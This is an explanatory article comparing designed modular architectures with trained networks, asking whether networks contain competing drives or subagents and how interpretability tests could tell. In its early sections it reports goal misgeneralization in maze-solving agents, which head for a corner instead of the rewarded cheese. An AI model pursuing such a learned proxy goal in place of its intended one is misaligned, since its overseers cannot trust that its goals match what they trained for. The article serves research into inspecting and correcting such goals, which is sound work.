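# Competing subagents in trained neural networks: the comparison with designed modular architectures

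## The question and the terms it needs

A subagent is a part of a larger system that pursues a goal of its own. When several subagents compete, what the system does depends on which one prevails or on how their outputs combine. From the 1950s on, some researchers built programs, robots and models of the mind out of simple competing parts. They wrote both the parts and the *arbitration*, the rule that turns the parts' conflicting outputs into one action. Some researchers now describe neural networks in the same terms, as collections of drives, "shards" or subagents that bid for actions. These networks are produced by a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes their parts, so researchers have to find out afterwards what division of labour, if any, exists inside.

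Networks trained to solve mazes show the difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, a network trained only with cheese exactly in the corner went to the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. This network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. The cheese's distance from the corner and from the fork between the two routes partly predicted which.

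On one account, the network has two parts. One raises the odds of moves towards cheese, more strongly when cheese is near, and the other raises the odds of moves towards the corner. At the fork, the part with the stronger effect usually determines the move. On a rival account, a single computation takes in the whole maze and scores each move, and the cheese and the corner are two factors in it. Similarly, a formula for house prices can have a term for floor area and a term for location without having separate parts that compete to set the price. This second possibility is called *blended computation*, in which shared components serve many functions at once and no part has a separable goal or output. Both accounts fit the mouse's path, so choosing between them requires looking inside the network.

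### What training does

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It consists of simple units arranged in *layers*, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The units' outputs are called *activations*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with the input. The maze network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture and outputs a score for each of five actions: the four directions and staying put. It has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies its own small set of weights at every position in the picture.

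Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the *loss* measures how bad the network's output is, and *gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight $w$ the procedure calculates the slope of the loss $L$, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

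where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. All the weights move together, each according to its own effect on one shared loss. Nothing in the rule keeps different functions in different places, and nothing in it prevents that either.

Networks differ in where their loss comes from. Language models are first trained on *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a piece of one. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, each training step presents a sequence from a large body of text, and the model predicts the token that follows. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the text supplies a right answer at every position.

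*Reinforcement learning* has no such answer key. The system, called an *agent*, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*. Training makes actions more likely if they tended to lead to more reward. In the maze, reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the run, and nothing marked the individual moves as right or wrong. As long as the cheese stayed near the corner, a habit of heading for the corner earned almost as much as a habit of heading for the cheese, so the reward did little to favour either. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the trainers set the intended objective, and the one that the agent appears to optimise in new mazes its behavioural objective. When they widened the region in which the cheese could lie during training, their agents found it more often in fully random mazes, so the relative strength of the two habits was a matter of degree,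 although location kept its influence until the region was quite large. Developers of current chat models train them first by prediction and then by reinforcement.

### The inside of a language model

Most current language models are *transformers*, and much of the evidence about conflict inside networks comes from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of how they work. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the list as input, computes something from it and adds the result to it. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The stream does no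 processing of its own and serves as a shared memory through which the layers communicate.

Two kinds of layer add to it. Feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) work on each token's stream separately. Attention layers contain several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight to give to the current token and to each earlier one, and it also transforms what it takes from them. In symbols, its output at position $i$ is

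$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head passes on.

A transformer can hold separable parts, but its architecture does not guarantee any. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer are independent of one another and that each works in a small portion of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to portions that do not overlap and never interact. They also point out that components have to share dimensions, because a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers up to that point outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

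The maze network is not a transformer and has no attention heads. Its nearest equivalent to a head is the *channel*, a grid of activations whose positions correspond to positions in the maze image. It also has layers that add their results to a running total, but the sums in the next paragraphs do not apply to it directly.

At the end of a transformer, one last matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

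$$\text{logit}(w) = x \cdot u_w + \sum_c f_c \cdot u_w$$

Here $x$ is the initial encoding of the current token, $f_c$ is what component $c$ (a head or a feed-forward layer) added to the stream, and $u_w$ is the column of the last matrix that belongs to token $w$. (A normalisation step complicates this slightly; researchers often treat it as a fixed rescaling.) The *softmax* function then turns logits into probabilities:

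$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(w)}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}(v)}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two options, the one with the higher logit has a probability of about 73 per cent if the difference is 1 and about 88 per cent if it is 2. If the logits of "left" and "up" start equal, and one component adds 2 to "left" while another adds 1 to "up", the probability of "left" is about 73 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without the second component.

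That is weak evidence for separate parties, though it looks very much like two of them bidding against each other. The same sum exists in every transformer, whatever the model has learned and however much its functions overlap. Components also act on later components, not only on the output. Ferrando and colleagues work through a toy model with one head in each of two layers, leaving out the attention weights. Four paths lead from input to output: one bypasses both heads, one passes through each head alone, and one passes through both in turn. The contribution of that last path belongs to neither head alone.

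### Ablation and steering

To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. *Ablation* means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. Researchers do this by replacing its output with something uninformative, either zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a network into a state unlike any it normally reaches, in which case the damage reveals little about the component's ordinary role. Ablation can also make a component that normally contributes to the network's output appear to do nothing, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

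*Steering* instead adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representations without retraining the weights, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) defines it. The vector usually comes from a comparison. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives it from a positive and a negative set of prompts, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream. The added vector affects the logits directly, because the stream carries it to the output, and indirectly, because it changes the input to later layers. For the concepts of joy, depression and evil, the probability that the output expressed the concept followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. Mini and colleagues similarly steered the maze network by subtracting the difference that the presence of cheese makes to its activations, and the mouse headed for the cheese less often.

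Successful steering shows that a direction in the activations influences behaviour, but not that the direction belongs to one part. As *Don't Lose Focus* points out, changing the residual stream alters both the inputs to attention and the output of the feed-forward layers, so a single vector may affect behaviour through much of the network.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that a network contains competing drives may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

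The claim that a network contains competing subagents may mean only that treating the network as a contest between two pulls predicts its behaviour well. An observer can check this without examining the network's internals. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion of this kind: whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent optimises some reward than if it runs some arbitrary fixed policy. Several objectives can fit the same path. In their first test, an agent always ran to the right-hand end of a video-game level, which was consistent with aiming either to move right or to reach the wall there. Their further experiments favoured "move right".

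A stronger claim is that the network contains separable *mechanisms* that push towards different outputs on some inputs. A mechanism is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) argues for a claim of this kind about language models, partly by tracing how far the residual stream favours a factual or a counterfactual answer from layer to layer. Such a claim also needs support from interventions. If one mechanism is ablated, the other should keep doing what it did before. Neither mechanism needs a goal, since one that copies a name from earlier in the text may do so regardless of the result.

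The strongest claim is that the internals contain subagents. A subagent differs from other mechanisms mainly in that it would act differently if its actions had different effects on its goal. For example, part of the maze network might raise the score of "left" whenever there is cheese to the left. If a wall is added so that the route to the cheese starts by going up, and the part still raises "left", it is a reflex. If it raises "up" instead, it has passed at least one test for being a subagent that seeks cheese.

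A network with competing subagents would also have conflicting mechanisms, but conflicting mechanisms don't imply subagents, and behaviour alone establishes neither. It is easy to slip from one claim to the next. After showing that the maze network's choices depend on context, Mini and colleagues write that it "likely contains circuits that correspond to these goals". This was a reasonable guess about internals based on behaviour, but it had to be checked by looking for the circuits, which they went on to do.

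The answer matters in practice to anyone who wants to know what goals a trained system has. If the goals belong to separate subagents, an inspector who finds one goal, even a harmless one, still has to look for the others. If a single blended computation produces the behaviour, there may be no separate goals to list, and the inspector has to study how the whole computation weighs one consideration against another.

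It also matters for repair, as when a developer wants to delete one unwanted drive. Deletion works cleanly if the drive is a *module*, a part with a distinct function that one can change or remove with little effect on the other functions. In a blended network, the same deletion would damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep. It may also leave part of the drive in place. Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by editing the cheese-related channels they had found, but moving the actual cheese redirected it better, which suggested to them that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

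## How designed architectures let parts compete for control

When someone designs a system out of competing parts, a diagram of the parts exists before the system runs, so nobody has to search for them as Mini and colleagues had to search for cheese-related channels in the maze network. Much of the language that people now apply to trained networks comes from such designs. In four of them, published between 1959 and 1989, the parts compete in very different ways.

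### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, wanted a machine that could learn to recognise patterns such as letters or speech sounds. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) argued for building it from many parts that work at the same time, because handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and because "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than parts that all interact directly and in complex ways. He called the parts demons and arranged them in four levels.

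Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons, later called feature demons, each calculate something about it, such as how clearly it contains a vertical stroke. Above them, a cognitive demon for each possible answer weighs those results and produces a number called a shriek. A single decision demon at the top "merely selects the loudest", as Selfridge puts it.

Suppose the input is a printed R. Three computational demons score its features from 0 to 10, giving 10 for a vertical stroke, 10 for a closed loop and 8 for a slanting leg. Each cognitive demon multiplies these scores by its own weights and adds up the products. The table below shows the totals for some invented weights. The last column is for an R with a smudge over its leg, which cuts the leg's score to 2.

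| Cognitive demon | Weights (stroke, loop, leg) | Shriek for a clean R | Shriek for a smudged R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2, 2, 3 | 64 | 46 |
| P | 3, 3, −3 | 36 | 54 |
| K | 2, −3, 3 | 14 | −4 |

The machine correctly classifies the clean letter as an R but classifies the smudged one as a P, an expected mistake because a P is an R without the leg. R wins the first contest by 28 and P wins the second by 8. The arbitration is *winner-take-all*, so in both cases the machine outputs one letter, and neither the margin nor the losing demons affect it.

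The cognitive demons are only partly separate because they share calculations. In a simpler version of the design, each cognitive demon did all its own calculations. Selfridge then moved the calculations that several of them had in common down to a shared level, creating the computational demons. In the example, only the set of weights belongs to the R demon alone, and removing the demon for vertical strokes would change the totals for R, P and K.

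### The society of mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained the whole mind as made of many parts called agents, each able to do only some simple thing that takes no thought. A group of agents considered as a unit is an agency. Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, and it relies on other agents to choose a place for the tower, add a block and decide whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block is too big a job for one agent, so Add calls on Find, Get and Put, which call on agents for seeing, grasping, moving and releasing.

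Under what Minsky calls the principle of noncompromise, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If the conflict isn't settled soon, other agents take control (quoted from the book in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*). Suppose an agent for play is in charge, with one subordinate for building towers and another for knocking them down. As long as the two block each other, the play agent weakens, until perhaps an agent for eating takes over and the child leaves the blocks. Both subordinates then lose, and their demands are never averaged. Pandemonium has no such penalty for close contests, because the size of the winning margin doesn't matter.

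Minsky also describes a way to settle disputes by adding agents, so that the arbitration rule itself can develop. His colleague Seymour Papert had suggested that mental growth depends partly on new administrative ways to use what one already knows. In *Papert's Principle*, a section of the same book, Minsky applies this to a child who compares quantities. When someone pours water from a wide jar into a narrow one, the water looks like more because it is taller, and like less because it is thinner. Ranking the two agents, Tall and Thin, in a fixed order would still lead to mistakes, so Minsky puts an administrator called Appearance above them. It answers "more" when only Tall is active and "less" when only Thin is active. When both are active, it gives no answer and leaves the question to other agencies.

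Minsky's *The Society of Mind* is a theory of the mind, and much of it is not precise enough to program. Minsky writes that there is "nothing very technical" in the book. Someone building the society would need a formula for an agent's strength, a rate at which disputes reduce that strength, and a format for the information agents send one another.

### The subsumption architecture

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built competing parts into a working robot. Most mobile robots at the time used a chain of stages (sensing, mapping, planning, carrying out the plan and controlling the motors) and could not run until every stage existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the problem by behaviour instead. He first built a complete control system that only kept the robot from hitting things, tested it thoroughly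 and never changed it again. By the time of the paper, he had also finished a layer for wandering about and begun one for exploring. These were the first three of eight planned levels, the highest of which would reason about how objects behave.

Each layer consists of modules, and each module is a *finite state machine*, a device with a handful of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Sixteen states were more than enough for every module Brooks had written. The modules share no memory and communicate only by sending messages along fixed wires. A message is often lost because a newer one replaces it before the receiving module reads it.

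A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. *Inhibition* blocks a module's output for a set time. *Suppression* blocks the messages that would normally reach a module's input and substitutes others.

The two finished layers show how this works. The robot has a ring of twelve sonar sensors. In the bottom layer, a module called Feelforce treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, which falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to the Turn module and the robot moves away. Meanwhile, Collide sends a signal that halts forward motion if it detects an object straight ahead. The second layer adds Wander, which generates a new heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid, which combines that heading with the forces from the obstacles. The command from Avoid suppresses the one from Runaway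 at the input to Turn, so Runaway keeps computing but its output no longer has any effect.

This is *fixed priority*. A command from Avoid replaces one from Runaway, however strong the force behind Runaway's command. The priority applies to particular wires, not to whole layers. Avoid doesn't block Collide, so the robot still stops for an object in its path. In a simulation with the third layer connected, the planned route suppressed the wandering while obstacle avoidance kept working.

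The fixed wiring also determines what an engineer can safely remove. Removing the upper layers leaves the complete control system that Brooks had tested before he added them. Removing the bottom layer would disable the one above it, because Avoid needs the force that Feelforce computes. Only the upper layers are therefore modules in the strict sense.

Brooks concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. His robot still has arbitration, which happens wherever a suppressing or inhibiting wire ends on the wiring diagram. The design also allows compromise, because the Avoid module adds forces together. When a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall sometimes nearly cancelled out, so Avoid sent no command and the robot stood still. To handle this, Brooks had included a module called Whenlook, which starts a search for a new route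 whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds.

### Maes's action-selection network

In Brooks's robot, the designer decides in advance which part overrides which. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, wanted the choice to depend on the situation and the robot's current goals. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes an agent as a collection of "competence modules" that activate and inhibit one another, and the choice of action emerges from this process. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) sets out the basic algorithm.

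Every competence module has three lists: the conditions that must hold before it can run, the facts it should make true, and the facts it should make false. For example, the module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Running it should make "board in hand" true and the two conditions false. Each module also has an activation level, a number that changes as the program runs.

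At every time step, activation flows into the network from outside. Modules gain activation when the robot perceives some of their conditions. They also gain it from any goal they could achieve, in proportion to that goal's strength. In one of Maes's examples, the goal of sanding a board has strength 40 and the robot's goal of spray-painting itself has strength 90. Modules lose activation if they would undo a goal that the robot has already achieved and should preserve.

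Activation also spreads between modules. A module that can't run yet passes some of its activation back to the modules that could supply its missing conditions. A module that can run passes some forward to the modules it would make possible. All modules reduce the activation of any module that would undo a condition they depend on.

Suppose the robot has a board within reach, an empty hand and the goal of sanding the board. The goal raises the activation of the sanding module, which cannot run because the hand is empty. The sanding module therefore passes activation back to the pick-up module, which also gains activation from what the robot perceives. Once the pick-up module's activation is high enough, the robot picks up the board and that module's activation drops to zero. The sanding module can now run. It also lowers the activation of the module for putting the board down, because sanding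 requires the robot to be holding the board. The robot thus completes the steps in the right order without any part of the program planning the sequence.

A module is selected if it has the highest activation among the modules that can run and whose activation exceeds a preset threshold. Ties are broken at random. Maes calls the solution distributed, and this is true of the build-up of activation, because no single part works out how good each action would be. The final selection is not distributed in the same way, because some procedure has to compare the activation levels of all the eligible modules and pick the highest.

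Five parameters govern the whole network. One is the threshold, and raising it gives activation longer to spread, so the robot looks further ahead but reacts more slowly. The others set how much influence the goals have, how much the current situation has, how strongly conflicts inhibit, and how much activation carries over from earlier steps. If the conflict parameter is larger than the goal parameter, the robot gives preserving what it has achieved more weight than achieving anything new. Maes first set the parameters by trial and error, which was very difficult in some cases, and the settings did not adapt when the task changed. In 1991 she therefore added a second network of the same kind, whose actions adjusted the first network's parameters. Tyrrell (1994) tested the mechanism in a simulated animal's environment and traced several deficiencies to central aspects of its design.

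### Rules for settling a conflict

Side by side, the designs differ most in what makes a part strong and in how they settle conflicts.

| | Pandemonium | Society of mind | Subsumption | Maes's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Demon | Agent or agency | Finite state machine | Competence module |
| What it receives | Results from the level below | Calls and signals from other agents, in no fixed format | Messages from sensors and other modules | Activation from perception, goals and other modules |
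| What it puts out | A number | Its own simple action, or calls on other agents | A message | Activation for other modules; an action, if selected |
| What sets its strength | Weighted features | Partly, how well its subordinates agree | Nothing; its place in the wiring decides | Activation built up over time |
| What settles a conflict | The decision demon | An administrator, or takeover by a rival agent | The junctions where suppressing and inhibiting wires end | A comparison of all eligible modules |
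| What the designer fixes | Levels, features, possible answers | No working system to specify | Modules, wires, blocking times | The three lists, the goals, five parameters |

The rule for settling conflicts between parts can matter as much as the parts themselves. Suppose a robot has one part for reaching a charger and another for avoiding obstacles. The charger part gives 6 points to turning left, 4 to going straight and 0 to turning right. The obstacle part gives 0 to turning left, 4 to going straight and 5 to turning right. Under winner-take-all, the highest single score decides, so the robot turns left. If the obstacle part has fixed priority, the robot turns right. If the robot adds the scores, a rule known as *summed votes*, it goes straight, which has 8 points in total although neither part ranked it first. Predicting what the robot will do therefore requires knowing the rule as well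 as the parts.

In an *auction*, the parts pay for control. If each part bids its highest score, the charger part wins with 6 and the robot turns left, as it would under winner-take-all. Unlike under winner-take-all, the winner has then spent some of its budget and may be unable to outbid the obstacle part next time. None of the four designs uses an auction, but agent economies, in which parts pay one another and earn rewards, depend on auctions.

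Real designs mix these rules. The decision demon uses winner-take-all, but each cognitive demon gets its total by adding up evidence. A module in Maes's network likewise adds up activation from many sources before the final comparison. Brooks used fixed priority between Avoid and Runaway, but a sum of forces inside Avoid. All three systems therefore combine some considerations and make others compete, and the designer chose which to combine. For example, Brooks could have assigned Wander's heading and the force pushing the robot away from obstacles to two competing modules, but he added them together in one.

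Despite these differences, the designs share features that make it reasonable to call them contests. The designer names each part and knows its boundaries. The parts usually bid in a common form, so a rule can compare the bids: shrieks in Pandemonium, activation levels in Maes's network, and commands arriving at the same input in Brooks's robot. (Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, also has specialised processes competing for a common channel.) Each of the three working designs also has an identifiable arbiter, though in Brooks's robot it is a set of junctions rather than a single component. The society of mind is the least definite on these points, since Minsky gives no common scale for comparing agents.

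A transformer's residual stream is likewise a common channel and its logits are a common scale, but the names and the boundaries are missing.

### Most of the parts are mindless

Minsky kept his agents simple because if the parts of a mind had thoughts and feelings of their own, he would have to explain those too, and the theory would be circular. So when he writes that "your THIRST agents want you to drink the tea", he can't mean "want" in its full sense. Maes compares her competence modules to Minsky's mindless agents. In her network, the goals and their strengths belong to the robot as a whole, and their only effect on a module is to raise or lower its activation.

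Brooks's modules are the clearest example of how such parts fail the test for a subagent. If a fault reversed the robot's motors, the Runaway module would keep sending commands to move away from an obstacle, and each command would drive the robot closer to it. The module has no record of what its commands achieve and no way to change them if they fail. Brooks describes the robot under the bottom layer alone as sitting "contented" in an empty space until something approaches, but it sits still only because the force has fallen below a threshold. He knew that observers can read too much into behaviour. The first of his nine design principles is that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that an observer may be ascribing the complexity to the organism.

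Larger units come closer to having goals. Builder, together with everything it calls on, adds blocks until the tower is high enough, so the outcome affects what it does next. Maes's network as a whole goes further because it uses explicit descriptions of what actions should achieve. If a programmer deleted "board in hand" from the expected effects of picking up a board, and rebuilt the links to match, activation would stop flowing from the sanding module to the pick-up module. The robot's choices therefore depend on the expected effects of its actions, but the programmer has to make the change, and no single module uses the information on its own. The classical designs are good precedents for competing parts, but they give much weaker support to the idea of competing agents. Anyone who cites Minsky to show that a trained network contains several little goal-seekers is claiming more than he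 did for most of his own agents.

### Diverse parts or one learning network

When Selfridge published his design in 1959, researchers were already pursuing two approaches to machine learning. One started with a randomly connected network and trained it with reward and punishment. The other started with a highly organised network built to learn only specific things. The first promised general-purpose learning machines, but the second was much more efficient.

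The disagreement returned in the late 1980s. By then researchers could train networks with several layers by gradient descent, and the networks developed useful internal features that nobody had specified. Some hoped that one kind of network and one learning rule would be enough for most of intelligence. Papert argued against this in 1988, saying that even if all minds used some common mechanism, it would not explain what the complex systems built from it can do, and that different tasks may call for different machinery. In 1991 Minsky criticised both the researchers who relied on neural networks alone and those who relied on symbols and logic alone. He wanted systems that combined many methods. One of his objections to networks was that they store what they learn as a mass of numbers, which other parts of a system can't easily inspect or reuse. His book had also favoured using many methods.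 *Examining the Society of Mind* notes that Minsky did not look for one basic principle behind all thinking, whether a universal method of inference, an all-purpose representation or a unifying mathematical theory.

Minsky and Papert's case for diverse parts has not held up well as a forecast of which approach would produce capable machines, since today's language models are largely uniform networks. But they also claimed that a capable mind has to contain diverse parts, and the success of uniform networks does not refute that, because a network that starts out uniform may develop specialised parts during training.

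Pandemonium has elements of both sides of this dispute. The designer chooses its levels and divides it into demons, as Minsky would have wanted, but its weights can change with experience. Selfridge wrote that no one can know the ideal construction in advance, so the machine should contain "the seeds of self-improvement".

In the example above, a teacher could tell the machine that the smudged letter was an R. A simple correction rule might then add one-fiftieth of each feature's score to the R demon's weight for that feature and subtract the same amount from the P demon's weight. The R demon's weights would become 2.2, 2.2 and 3.04, and the P demon's 2.8, 2.8 and −3.04. The smudged R would then score 50.08 for R and 49.92 for P, so the machine would narrowly choose R. It would still recognise a clean P, which has no leg, by 56 to 44.

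A cognitive demon with weights like these does the same arithmetic as an output unit in a neural network, and its shriek corresponds to a logit. Pandemonium is interpretable because the designer chose the features and so knows what each computational demon measures. If training also set the weights that determine the features, Pandemonium would still have its levels, but nobody could say in advance what any demon was for or whether it did only one job.

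## What would make part of a network a subagent

Researchers can show that part of a trained network affects its behaviour without showing that the part is a subagent, which is a much stronger claim. Five terms help distinguish the possible claims: component, mechanism, module, context-dependent drive and subagent.

### From component to subagent

A *component* is any piece of a network that someone can point to, such as a unit, a channel or an attention head, regardless of what it does. A maze network with random weights already has all its channels before training, though probably none of them does anything identifiable.

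To show that some components form a *mechanism*, a researcher has to identify a computation they carry out together. Even then, it may be impossible to remove that computation without disrupting others. Suppose the same units in the maze network locate both the walls and the mouse. A researcher could identify the wall-finding computation, but silencing those units would also leave the network unable to locate the mouse.

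A *module* also has to be separable. A wall-finder with its own units would qualify, because a researcher could remove it and leave the ability to locate the mouse intact. But it would not push the mouse toward any particular place, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner both depend on the walls.

A *context-dependent drive* consistently moves behaviour towards some kind of result in certain contexts. The reflex from the maze example is such a drive. It makes "left" more likely whenever cheese lies to the left, even if a wall blocks the way. A *subagent* must also adjust to the effects of its actions, which the reflex doesn't do.

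The middle of the order is less strict than it looks, because a drive can be spread over components that also serve other functions. Such a drive has a direction but isn't a module. Cheese-seeking in the maze network may be like this, since editing the channels that Mini and colleagues found redirected the mouse less effectively than moving the cheese did. It is fair to call something like this a drive, as long as nobody infers that a developer could delete it.

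### Candidate criteria

Sensitivity to effects is one of several properties a part might need to count as an agent. The others are a boundary, its own objective, a world model or the ability to plan, and persistence across contexts. People who speak of subagents rarely say which of these they mean.

The requirement that a subagent have an objective is easy to meet if "objective" is defined loosely. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the logarithm of each outcome's probability as the agent's utility for that outcome. They point out that any way of splitting a network's logits into a sum fits this model. Suppose a network gives "left", "up" and "right" logits of 3, 1 and 0. Someone can write these as (4, −2, 0) plus (−1, 3, 0) and describe one agent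 that favours "left" and another that favours "up". But (2, 0, 0) plus (1, 1, 0) gives the same total, and nothing in the network makes one split more correct than the other. The definition suits their purpose, which is to prove theorems about how distributions combine, but it can't show that a network contains agents because every network meets it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a stricter measure. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. For a single choice among $n$ options, they compare a system's policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) with policies $\pi_\beta$ that pursue a utility function $U$ more or less reliably:

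$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the action chosen, and $\pi_\beta$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$. The result measures how much better the goal predicts the action than random guessing does. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

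The measure applies to any variable in a causal model, so a researcher could in principle apply it to the output of one part of a network. On open ground, however, the reflex and a true cheese-seeker would both score 0.69, because they behave differently only when a wall is in the way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that changing a system's circumstances may distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the usual data.

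Planning seems too strong a requirement for a subagent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

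A world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action, is a more plausible requirement, but it may not belong to any single part of the network. Several drives may rely on one map of the maze. Shard theorists, who describe networks as collections of learned drives, deny that these drives are full subagents partly because they expect them to share a world model. Researchers can look for the map with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact off a network's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to test whether goal-relevant information is present before and after a model reasons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any part of the network uses it, or which part does.

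Requiring persistence rules out memorised responses. A part that pushes towards cheese in only one maze has learned a response to that particular image. Persistence is a matter of degree, so there is no exact number of mazes that would be enough. A drive may also be persistent even if it is inactive most of the time, as long as it has the same effect whenever it is active.

### The causal test and the frozen network

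*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers' sensitivity to prices had changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

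Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves as chosen with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse moves as chosen only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

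Two further interventions show what the mouse is adapting for. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that is after cheese stops adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse should stop adjusting to the cheese's location as well. A system that kept adjusting would be doing so for some reason other than the effects of its choice.

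All these changes apply to a long series of trials, and the experimenter records the policy after learning has settled. A mouse that can learn only from earlier trials cannot adapt to a change made in a single one. Kenton and colleagues accept that an existing thermostat is therefore not an agent, since it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, they hold that a policy learned by reinforcement is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but that the training process that produced it is.

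One part of the maze network raises "left" when cheese is to the left. Suppose the controls were reversed so that "left" moved the mouse right. If nothing in the picture revealed the reversal and the weights were frozen, the part would still raise "left". Any part of any frozen network would also carry on as before, even one that sought cheese in every other sense, so no part passes the test if it is taken literally.

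Allowing retraining doesn't fix this test. If the whole network learns again with reversed controls, all its parts adjust to lower a single loss. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues describe assigns decisions that serve one shared utility to one agent. In their example, it wrongly merges a person and a robot that share a goal. It would likewise find one agent in the retrained network, whatever the internal organisation. Retraining only the part, with the rest frozen, makes the test too easy to pass, because gradient descent would adapt almost anything with adjustable weights to some extent, perhaps even an edge detector.

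A more useful version of the test keeps the weights fixed and lets the network see the change. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. Adding a wall to the picture does the same for the maze network. Reversed controls would also be testable if the network's input included its earlier moves and their results. So the test doesn't need retraining when the change shows up in the input, but otherwise it is uninformative about a frozen part. Even a pass is limited evidence, since training may have supplied a separate response for each kind of change the experimenter tried.

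A subagent must also include the units that do the adapting. Suppose one group of units finds the route to the cheese and another makes the first move on that route more likely. After someone adds a wall, the second group switches from "left" to "up", but only because its input has changed. Alone, it is a reflex that responds to the route-finder, but the two groups together pass the test. If the route-finder also finds the route to the corner, a corner-seeking subagent would have to include it too, so the two supposedly competing subagents would overlap.

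### Dennett's shrinking homunculi

Talk of agents inside a system faces an older objection. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2013), philosophers traditionally regard a *homunculus*, or little man in the head, as fatal to a theory of mind because someone would still have to explain how the little man works.

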